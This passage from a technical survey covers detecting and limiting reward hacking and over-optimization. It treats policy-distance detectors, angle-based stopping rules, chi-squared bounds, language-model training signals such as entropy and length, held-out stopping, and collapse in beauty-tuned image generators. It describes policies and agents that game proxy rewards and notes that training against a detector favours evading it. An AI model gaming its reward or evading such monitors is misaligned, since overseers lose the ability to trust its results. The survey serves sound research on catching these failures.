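The Hellinger distance, in the paper's version, is

H = ½ × sum over actions of (√P − √Q)²

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives both 0.5, JSD is about 0.10 and H about 0.11. Unlike KL divergence, neither measure depends on the order of the policies, and neither can become infinite. A detector then summarizes the distances along a rollout by their mean or their range, and a higher number means a more suspicious policy.

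| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | AUROC, mean JSD | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Highway merge, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Highway merge, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
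| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Distance from a trusted policy clearly carries some information, but no detector was reliable across tasks. Mean JSD did worse than guessing on the COVID task, where the range of the Hellinger distance did well.

A plausible reason is that averaging obscures rare but important differences. Suppose a hacking policy acts exactly like the trusted one on 195 of 200 days, but tightens restrictions early on the other 5, when its behavior is completely different. Its daily Hellinger distances from the trusted policy have a mean of 0.025 and a range of 1. A harmless policy with a distance of 0.05 every day has a mean of 0.05 and a range of 0, so it looks more suspicious than the hacking policy if they are ranked by mean, but not if they are ranked by range. To choose between the mean and the range, a developer would need to have labelled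 examples or know in advance what kind of hacking to expect.

The samples are also small. The bottleneck task has only 3 acceptable policies, so its AUROC of 0.89 means that the detector correctly ranked 24 of 27 pairs of one acceptable and one problematic policy. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score across all thresholds, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. In the merge task with wrong weights, all three detectors reached 0.82, the same score as flagging all ten policies.

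### Why a better policy can also raise the alarm

If a trusted policy gets mediocre results, another policy can only improve on them by acting differently. This happened in Riverraid, which isn't part of Polynomaly. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger policies behaved very differently, but the change was an improvement. They shot less but flew so well that they earned more points by passing checkpoints.

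*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests this weakness directly in a small experiment. The author trained a language model with half a billion parameters to play Wordle and recorded 2,000 of its games. For each new policy, the author estimated what share of those games would still be informative about how the new policy plays, and a share below 0.05 raised the alarm.

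The share was 0.00 for all three hacking policies tested, 0.03 for a policy that had truly become better at Wordle, and 0.64 for a harmless variation. The alarm therefore went off for the improved policy as well as the hacking ones. Six diagnostics based on the same data all failed a test of whether they responded specifically to hacking.

Another statistic looked more promising. It measures how often a new policy chooses words that the original policy would play only through random exploration. The rate was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for a policy that was simply bad, and 15–16% for the hacking policies. The author treats this as a pattern to investigate, because the study used one random seed and did not test a hacking policy that stays close to the original. The hacking policies may also have been unusually easy to tell apart, because they were trained to imitate a scripted cheater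 after seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed.

Distance can therefore help developers choose which policies to inspect, but someone still has to judge them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* makes this judgment part of training, using several of Pan and colleagues' simulators. Its method pairs rollouts from the current policy with rollouts from a reference policy and collects preferences between them. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy had scored too highly.

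The method matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network, so the reference doesn't have to be good. The preferences came from the simulator's true reward, however, so the experiments did not test how well people could make these judgments. In the insulin task, longer training against the repaired reward eventually made the true result worse, so a repaired reward still needs monitoring. In separate work, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) found that language models recognize reward hacks in coding tasks better when they compare rollouts than when they judge each one alone.

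Developers could also add a distance detector to the training objective, but training would then favour policies that evade it. Pan and colleagues conclude that detectors used this way must withstand deliberate optimization, which theirs were not designed to do.

### When similar actions lead somewhere different

Comparing actions can also miss hacking. *Correlated Proxies* shows this in the insulin simulator, where the true reward is patient health and the proxy puts weight on saving money. A policy trained on the proxy gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step. The two policies' actions looked similar, but the small differences added up, and the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

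To catch this, a detector must compare the situations that policies reach as well as the actions they take. A policy's occupancy measure records both. For each pair of a state s and an action a, it adds up how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = sum over steps t of γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For a robot with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. A policy that always takes the first action therefore has the occupancy measure (10, 0), and a policy that chooses at random has (5, 5).

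A policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. If the first action has a reward of 1 and the second has a reward of 0, these two policies have expected total rewards of 10 and 5.

### The angle between two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues explain over-optimization geometrically, using occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. A reward function is a direction in the same space. Training on a proxy moves the policy's occupancy measure through the shape, roughly along the path that raises the proxy reward fastest.

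They measure how wrong a proxy is by the projected angle between it and the true reward. The projection removes differences between rewards that can't affect how they rank policies. For the robot, rewards of (1, 0) and (2, 1) both favour the first action by 1. Every policy divides a fixed total of 10 between the two actions, so adding the same amount to both actions' rewards doesn't change the ranking. The projection therefore subtracts the average from each reward, which turns both pairs into (0.5, −0.5) and makes the angle between them zero.

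An angle of 0° means two rewards rank all policies identically, and 180° means they rank them in opposite orders. *STARC* (2023) studies a family of distances that includes the projected angle, and shows that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly.

While the policy is inside the shape, it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also increases any true reward whose direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and each later turn takes it further from the proxy's direction. If it ends up moving at more than 90° to the true reward's direction, the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

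To see how often this happens, the researchers simulated small environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, and worlds with random or tree-shaped connections. They created proxies by blending each true reward with a random one in different proportions, then optimized each proxy with increasing strength. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. That figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it doesn't estimate how common over-optimization is in real systems. Proxies at a larger angle to the true reward tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference.

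### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Suppose the developer knows that the projected angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Training produces a sequence of policies, of which πᵢ is the i-th. Corollary 1 in the paper gives the rule, which is to stop at the smallest i for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖

Here J is the expected total proxy reward, ηᵢ is the occupancy measure of πᵢ, MR₁ is the projected proxy reward, and the double bars denote vector length. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance the policy moves. If this ratio decreases over training, as the corollary assumes, πᵢ has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy in the sequence. The guarantee covers every true reward function of a given magnitude within θ of the proxy.

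If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the left side equals ‖MR₁‖ × cos φ. The rule therefore stops training when φ exceeds 90° − θ.

This is easy to check in two dimensions. Suppose the projected proxy and the true reward both have length 1 and are at most 30° apart. The threshold is then sin 30°, or 0.5. Training first moves in the proxy's direction, then turns to 50° from it at the boundary and to 70° at the next corner.

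| Angle of step to proxy | Proxy gain per unit moved | Largest possible angle to true reward | True gain in the worst case | True gain in the best case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 30° | 0.87 | 1.00 | Continue |
| 50° | 0.64 | 80° | 0.17 | 0.94 | Continue |
| 70° | 0.34 | 100° | −0.17 | 0.77 | Stop |

The step at 50° is at most 80° from the true reward, so it still increases that reward. The step at 70° may be 100° from the true reward and reduce it, so training stops, even though the proxy reward would have kept rising. The table also shows that this caution can forfeit a gain. If the true reward lies on the other side of the proxy, the rejected step would have increased it by 0.77 per unit.

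In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. The theory guarantees this when θ is correct, and Karwowski and colleagues could calculate the real angle because they had constructed both rewards. But the rule also gave up some true reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random worlds to about 44% in the grids with a cliff. In the random worlds, the median loss was only about 0.1%, but some runs lost nearly all the true reward.

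These losses are unsurprising because about four in five data points had no fall to prevent, and stopping early in those cases could only reduce the true reward. The researchers recommend the method for situations where avoiding a fall is essential.

Setting θ too small can remove the protection. If the developer assumes 30° but the real angle is 45°, the rule still allows the step at 50°, which may be 95° from the true reward and reduce it. In the worst case, the policy can lose as much as it would with no stopping rule. An unnecessarily large θ is safe but stops training sooner.

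### Where a bound on the angle could come from

This method needs outside information to bound the angle θ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are roughly orthogonal, which means the angle between them is about 90°. When θ is 90°, the rule allows only steps exactly in the proxy's direction, so training stops at the first turn. A developer needs evidence to justify a much smaller bound.

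Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways to bound or estimate the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the proxy is a learned reward model, its learning algorithm and the amount of training data may imply a bound. If experts can evaluate the true reward but doing so is expensive, developers can estimate the angle from a sample of expert judgments.

The sample has to cover behaviour that the current policy rarely shows. Suppose a robot has one state and four actions, with true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 6. If the starting policy never takes the fourth action, the two rewards have a correlation of 1 on everything it does, but the projected angle between them across all four actions is about 119°. Training on the proxy would lead to the worst action. This helps explain why Pan and colleagues found hacking despite high correlations, because good agreement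 on the behaviour already seen doesn't limit the error elsewhere.

Developers can also use the rule to decide when to gather more information, instead of when to stop for good. When the next step becomes risky, experts evaluate more behaviour, developers improve the proxy and reduce θ, and training continues. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the experts' feedback keeps shrinking the angle towards zero. They do not test the procedure experimentally, and experts may struggle to give ever more accurate feedback on difficult tasks.

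The occupancy measure is also hard to calculate. It has one entry for every state-action pair, so large environments require estimates from rollouts. The researchers warn that these estimates may be noisy and take a lot of computation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives theoretical support for limiting optimization. It proves that, however little information a proxy can carry about the true reward, some proxy improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The result doesn't show where that limit lies for a given proxy.

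### Combining a trusted policy with occupancy measures

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the bound on the angle with an assumption about r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under a trusted starting policy. This assumption is easier to check, and the paper's definition of reward hacking already uses r. The correlation guarantees less as a new policy's occupancy measure moves further from the starting policy's.

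The paper measures that distance with the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, minus 1, after scaling each measure to add up to 1. If the starting policy divides its time 90–10 between two situations and the new policy divides it equally, χ² is 0.5 × (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × (0.5/0.1) − 1, or about 1.8. The true gain over the starting policy then satisfies

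true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations of the respective reward under the starting policy.

A developer can evaluate the right side of the inequality during training. Suppose r is 0.8. At one checkpoint the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1.44, so the true gain is at least 0.35. At a later checkpoint the proxy gain is 1.2, but χ² is 6.25, and the lower bound falls to about −0.38. The true reward may still have improved, but the bound no longer guarantees it. A negative bound therefore doesn't show that the true reward has started to decline.

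χ² also served as a penalty during training. In the insulin task, the starting policy had a true reward of about −73,000, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599,000. The best penalty based on actions alone left it at about −73,000, while the best one based on occupancy measures raised it to about −48,000. Training directly on the true reward reached −43,000. Penalties based on occupancy measures also worked better than those based on actions in the traffic, COVID and tomato-watering tasks.

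These results show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen penalty, but the researchers chose the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out this problem and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than those from the earlier method. But they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

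A correlation measured on the starting policy's behaviour places no limit on how bad the true reward could be in states that policy never visits, so a detector must at least flag when a new policy enters them. Both methods estimate the ratio of occupancy measures with a second neural network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that this network had been trained too little in the earlier method, and that some of the resulting policies still entered unfamiliar states. With more training, they did so much less often. In the COVID and insulin tasks, the network detected no unfamiliar states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed them.

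## Language-model training runs: length, repetition, entropy and held-out tests

Developers who train a language model rarely have a simulator or a gold reward to check the model against. But training produces thousands of rollouts, and developers can calculate simple statistics from them with almost no extra compute. They can also pause training at intervals to run held-out tests, which take more compute but measure something closer to the true objective.

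### Cheap signals and what moves them

| Signal | How to compute it | Failure that moves it | Harmless change that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | Average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per output | Padding that earns proxy reward | Fuller explanations, or harder prompts |
| Repetition | Share of short word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same output | Loops and stock phrases | More code or tables, or longer outputs |
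| Entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | A fall: only one way of answering is left. A rise: incoherent text | Fewer errors, or less redundant wording |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of rewards among answers to one prompt | Near-identical rollouts | Success on nearly every attempt |
| KL divergence | Average difference in log probability between the policy and its starting model | A sudden jump into unfamiliar behaviour | A new but equally good format |
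| Gradient norm | Square root of the sum of squared slopes of the training loss, one slope per weight | A spike before a numerical breakdown | A batch with more mixed successes and failures |
| Unparseable outputs | Share of outputs that the checker cannot read | Drift away from the required format | A stricter parser, or a length limit that cuts answers short |

The phrase "the cat sat the cat sat" contains five two-word sequences, and two of them repeat earlier ones, so its repetition rate is 40%. This statistic measures repetition only within one output. It would not have revealed that 94% of Raychev and colleagues' stories opened with the same line, because each story contained the line once. Developers also need to compare outputs with one another. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions another pattern worth counting, the repetition of rare tokens that score well because of flaws in the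 reward model's training.

A KL limit needs a unit because some training code averages the divergence over tokens and some sums it over the whole answer. A limit of 0.5 nats per token allows 100 nats for a 200-token answer, while a limit of 0.5 nats per answer allows hardly any change.

A rise in unparseable outputs may come from the test setup. Verma's (2026) guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a mathematics model that looked broken because the test cut off its reasoning after 512 tokens. The model scored 90.5% with a 2,048-token limit, a better parser and reasoning mode switched off.

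### Entropy and the loss of variety

At each position in an output, the model gives every possible next token x a probability P(x). The entropy at that position is

H = −sum over tokens x of P(x) × ln P(x)

and the dashboard shows the average over positions. If the model is choosing between two words, an entropy of 0.4 nats corresponds to probabilities of about 87% and 13%, and an entropy of 0.05 to about 99% and 1%.

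Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes successful outputs more probable. If this goes too far, the rollouts become so alike that the policy stops finding better outputs. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a fall in entropy may reflect fewer errors, less redundant wording or the loss of useful solutions, and that average entropy can't distinguish between these. In its experiments, the runs with the highest entropy were not consistently the best. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task.

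Extreme entropy values are more informative. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the limits on how much one update can change a token's probability. Performance in mathematics was worse when entropy collapsed or exploded than when it stayed in a stable range.

Developers can also measure the variety of outputs directly, but the result depends on what they compare. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes variety in wording from variety in approach. Two proofs may share few phrases and still use the same idea. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that outputs lost variety in meaning but not in vocabulary, so counting distinct phrases would have missed the change.

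The same study shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce diversity. In one line of models, it removed 37% of the original model's diversity on a set of school math problems. In another line, which had already lost much of its diversity in earlier training, reinforcement learning increased diversity on most tasks. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept a median of 94% of their diversity.

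First-attempt accuracy can fail to reveal such a loss. In one of Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by about two points, but lowered the share solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three. This change helps a product that shows users one answer but hurts a system that generates many candidates and checks them.

### When every answer in a group gets the same reward

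If all the answers in a GRPO group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. For a pass-or-fail reward, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance within a group as

expected variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

where p is the chance of success and g is the number of answers. With eight independent answers, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 and 0.009 when p is 0.99. The share of groups with identical rewards rises from about 1% to 92%. A vanishing spread can therefore mean that the model has mastered the prompts. Verma also describes a mathematics run in which the loss was zero on 70% of steps, but the model kept learning on the others.

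In the harmful case, the answers are no longer independent. The overtraining study found that extended training on example solutions lowered a model's entropy from 0.227 to 0.120 nats before reinforcement learning began. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 64 attempts stayed between 90% and 93%. But during reinforcement learning, the low-entropy models wrote near-identical answers within each group, which removed the differences that GRPO needs.

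The spread of rewards has to be computed within each group. If the policy solves one prompt in all eight attempts and another in none, rewards vary widely across the batch, but neither group provides a training signal.

### Reading one dashboard step by step

Verma recommends watching five panels: entropy, the reward's mean and spread, KL divergence, gradient norm and the share of unparseable outputs. These are supposed to give a warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The main sign of collapse is a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05.

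One of Verma's runs shows how to use the panels. It trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs.

1. Before the run, the developer sets the alarms. Verma suggests an entropy floor of 0.10, breached for about ten steps in a row, and a maximum KL divergence of about 0.5. The code also scales down any gradient with a norm above 1.0.
2. Entropy starts at 0.42 and falls to 0.03 within 30 steps.
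3. The developer checks the reward spread, which has dropped to zero. If entropy were still normal, the likely cause would be prompts that are too easy or too hard.
4. The developer reads some rollouts. The answers within each group have become identical, and KL divergence has spiked, so the diagnosis is collapse.
5. The developer returns to an earlier checkpoint or changes the training settings. Verma's next run limited the updates that reduced entropy most and added a small KL penalty, and entropy held at 0.28.

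Verma calls the thresholds starting points and reports no miss rate or false-alarm rate for them. The entropy alarm also would not have given early warning in this run. If entropy fell evenly, it crossed 0.10 at step 25, and the ten-step condition was met at step 34, after entropy had reached 0.03. A person watching the slope could have reacted sooner.

Entropy cut-offs also don't transfer well between tasks. Verma's first search agent stopped exploring as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, so it never went below 0.05. Runs with a different kind of model had entropies between 2.6 and 3.8. A developer could instead measure the fall relative to each run's starting value, but it was 63% in the search agent and 93% in the bug-fixing model, so it's unclear where to set the cut-off.

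Verma advises against stopping a run on low entropy alone, because low entropy can accompany real improvement. When entropy is low, the developer should save a checkpoint and inspect the outputs. The developer should stop the run if the reward spread has also collapsed and held-out results are no longer improving. This should reduce false alarms, but it makes the decision depend on the held-out test.

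### When the reward keeps rising

The warning times above apply to unstable training, in which the reward eventually breaks too, whereas in over-optimization it may keep rising.

Another of Verma's runs went through both stages. A 4-billion-parameter search agent earned reward for correct answers and for using words from the retrieved text, and lost reward for excessive or repeated searches. It could earn the rewards for good behaviour even when its answer was wrong.

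| Step | Training score | Exact-match accuracy on held-out questions | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Real improvement |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Over-optimization |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Unstable training |

The agent had lost about a quarter of its accuracy by step 1,000, roughly 300 steps before the score collapsed. An alarm that went off 100 steps before the collapse would still have come about 200 steps after that loss was measurable.

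At step 1,000, the agent made only about one search per question, and its grounding score, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answers, was about 88%. These behavioural statistics looked good, but the reward included both. Once training rewards a statistic, it becomes part of the proxy and is no longer an independent check on that proxy.

### Length as a hard case

Output length is easy to measure and often rises during training on human preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much this increase contributes to the reward. They sorted outputs from before and after reinforcement learning into bands 20 tokens wide and measured the reward gain within each band.

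Suppose short answers earn a reward of 1 and long answers earn 2, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though neither short nor long answers earn more than before.

Singhal and colleagues applied this method to three tasks. They also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. Language models acting as simulated annotators compared each trained policy with the starting model.

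| Task | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. Length still accounted for most of the gain in two of the three tasks.

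Another comparison suggests that the extra length was more than padding. On general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. The policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Since its shorter answers did better, training for length must have changed something else about them. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. They also warn that the simulated annotators may be biased towards longer answers.

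*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people tend to rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, so a reward model with no preference for length might be wrong too. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a chat model whose answers became longer during training while it rose ten places in Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Some automatic chat benchmarks now correct scores for length, which removes an incentive to pad but may also penalize useful detail.

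Before training, developers can check how strongly a reward model favours length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sampled 50 answers per prompt, ranked them by reward and calculated the average length at each rank. This measures the preference but does not show whether it is justified.

For tasks with checkable answers, Verma suggests tracking the number of tokens per correct answer. If average length rises from 200 to 300 tokens while accuracy stays at 50%, this number rises from 400 to 600. If accuracy also rises, to 75%, the number stays at 400. Advice and essays have no count of correct answers, so a sensible check is to have people compare the longer answers with versions edited to remove the suspected padding.

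### Stopping when held-out scores fall

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out tests to stop training jobs automatically, for companies that run many jobs on shared hardware. The system stops a job when its score drops from the previous evaluation twice in a row, and keeps the job's best checkpoint.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulator with 200 jobs, repeated with five random seeds. In the main experiment, 80% of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 60% of these, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through the job and then fell. In the rest, it kept improving apart from noise. The stopping rules had no information about which jobs belonged to which group.

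| Rule | Share of stopped jobs that were over-optimized | Share of over-optimized jobs stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the held-out score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The last rule stops every healthy RLHF job, yet its false-alarm rate is only 64.5%. The denominator therefore seems to include other kinds of jobs, on which false alarms are easier to avoid. If only healthy RLHF jobs were counted, EvalStop's false-alarm rate would be about 2.3%.

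More noise made the rule less accurate. When the standard deviation of the evaluation noise was 0.01, the rule made no errors. At 0.05 it caught 88.9% of over-optimized jobs with a false-alarm rate of 7.2%, and at 0.12 it caught 69.6% with a false-alarm rate of 14.0%. Requiring four falls instead of two made the rule almost useless, because it stopped only two jobs instead of 93.

EvalStop reacts after quality has started to fall. If a run is evaluated at every 15% of its length and quality peaks at 60%, the second fall appears at 90%. The rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computation in the main experiment. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%, and evaluating every 30% reduced it to 0.7%.

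All the score curves were synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records. The healthy curves also kept rising, which favored the rule. If a real run has levelled off and its scores vary only through independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, and the chance of at least one such sequence over six evaluations is about 52%. Stopping does little harm if the plateau is permanent, but it forfeits any later improvement if the plateau is temporary.

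A drop in score is also harder to distinguish from noise on a small test. The search agent's fall from 26.8% to 19.9% would be about 0.7 standard errors on two independent sets of 36 questions, and 2.6 on sets of 500. Picking the checkpoint with the best of several noisy scores also tends to select a lucky one. Verma initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, and one checkpoint's score dropped from 66.7% to 55.6% on a larger test.

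Some benchmarks are less noisy than others. Lambert reports that repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but only 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point fall that would be unremarkable on GPQA would therefore be notable on MMLU. But scores on knowledge tests like MMLU are hard to change with this kind of training. Lambert recommends stable tests for finding badly broken runs, in which scores can drop by 10 to 20 points. A model could become much more verbose without any such drop.

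EvalStop cannot detect the loss of a quality that its evaluations do not measure, so it lets the job continue. Verma describes how this can happen with search agents. An agent that looks up answers can have the same accuracy on familiar questions as one that ignores the search tool and answers from memory. If training turned the first agent into the second, the held-out score would stay level and the counter would stay near zero, however large the test is. The loss would appear only on questions whose answers the model had not memorized.

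## Image generators trained on beauty scores

When developers over-optimize an image generator, people can often see the damage at a glance. This makes image generators a good test of whether automatic measures can detect such damage during training. One closely studied case is fine-tuning a text-to-image model to produce images that score higher for beauty.

### How training raises the score

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open model from 2022, typically takes 50 steps in these experiments. Reinforcement learning treats each step as an action, in which the model chooses a slightly cleaner image. The reward comes only at the end, when a separate model scores the finished image.

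The usual scorer is the LAION aesthetic predictor. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to turn an image into a list of numbers. It then uses those numbers to predict how people would rate the image's looks on a scale of about 1 to 10. The predictor doesn't receive the prompt, so a beautiful sunset scores well even if the user asked for a horse.

Developers can train on this score in two ways. DDPO uses ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs only the score of each finished image. DRaFT and ReFL calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score, then carry that information back through the denoising steps to the model's weights. These methods learn faster, but they can exploit the predictor's errors more directly.

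Either approach can include a KL penalty. At each step, the new model and the starting model both draw the next image from a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation σ but different means. The divergence between them is

KL = ‖difference between the means‖² / (2σ²)

Stable Diffusion v1.5 works on a compressed image of 16,384 numbers. Shifting the mean of each number by a tenth of a standard deviation in a single step gives a KL divergence of 16,384 × 0.01 / 2, or about 82 nats, so a KL limit chosen for a language model would not be a useful guide here.

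### Semantic collapse and diversity collapse

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares images from four successive checkpoints of a DRaFT run. As the aesthetic score rose, the images matched their prompts less and less and turned into abstract textures (semantic collapse), while their backgrounds and textures became very similar (diversity collapse).

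The reward penalizes neither failure, because the predictor does not use the prompt and scores each image separately. If a model can make images that score 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, making all three equally often gives an average score of 6.9, while always making the first gives 7.0.

Researchers track the two failures with different measures.

| Measure | What it computes | Failure that should lower it |
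|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the prompt | Semantic collapse |
| ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore | Predicted human preference for the image, given the prompt | Semantic collapse |
| LPIPS | Distance between two images, based on the internal features of an image-recognition network | Diversity collapse |
| DreamSim | Distance between two images, based on features tuned to people's judgments of similarity | Diversity collapse |

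LPIPS and DreamSim compare two images at a time, so researchers measure the diversity of a set by averaging the distance over many pairs. If three images have pairwise distances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, their diversity is 0.4.

Average LPIPS can miss a loss of diversity, depending on which pairs of images are compared. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports LPIPS both across all images and among images for the same prompt. If a developer generates eight images for each of 40 prompts, only about 2% of all pairs share a prompt. If the eight images for every prompt became identical, the overall average would therefore fall by only about 2%, while the average within prompts would fall to zero. If every animal instead appeared against the same background, the overall average would be the better one to check.

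### Following the measures as the score rises

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 40 simple animal prompts, with three random seeds per method. Their method, DAV, alternates between searching for varied, high-scoring images and training the model to imitate them. They also tested TDPO, a reinforcement learning method designed to limit over-optimization, and DAS, which searches for good images at generation time without changing the model.

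| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but only DRaFT lost prompt alignment and diversity. The results for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before over-optimization, so they understate how bad those runs became.

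LPIPS was a steadier signal than ImageReward. For DRaFT, LPIPS fell by 0.19, almost five times its standard deviation between runs, while ImageReward fell by 0.71, only slightly more than its standard deviation of 0.64. A threshold on ImageReward could therefore have detected over-optimization in one run and missed it in another.

Kang and colleagues found an even clearer contrast when they limited each method's queries to the aesthetic predictor. Between queries, SEIKO and their own method, SQDF, trained on an approximation of the predictor's scores. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used the predictor's scores directly.

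| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF had almost the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's images no longer matched their prompts and were much less varied. All three methods included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not prevent collapse.

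PPO shows why developers need both kinds of measure. Its LPIPS was almost as high as SQDF's, so a developer watching only LPIPS would have missed its very low ImageReward. Developers also have to judge each measure on its own scale. The 0.04 gap in HPSv2 between SEIKO and SQDF is large for that measure, which varied by only about 0.01 between runs of the same method.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) also reports diversity losses of this size. The average DreamSim distance was 0.75 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and about 0.43 for fine-tuned versions whose reward had more than doubled. The Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a sample, fell from 94 to between 44 and 48.

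### Changes that the reward cannot register

Image quality can also decline without lowering the reward. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) analyses this problem for a student model trained to produce in 5 steps an image like the one its teacher produces in 50. Encoders such as CLIP turn both images into lists of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between these lists. The aesthetic predictor also works through an encoder, so the same argument should apply to beauty scores.

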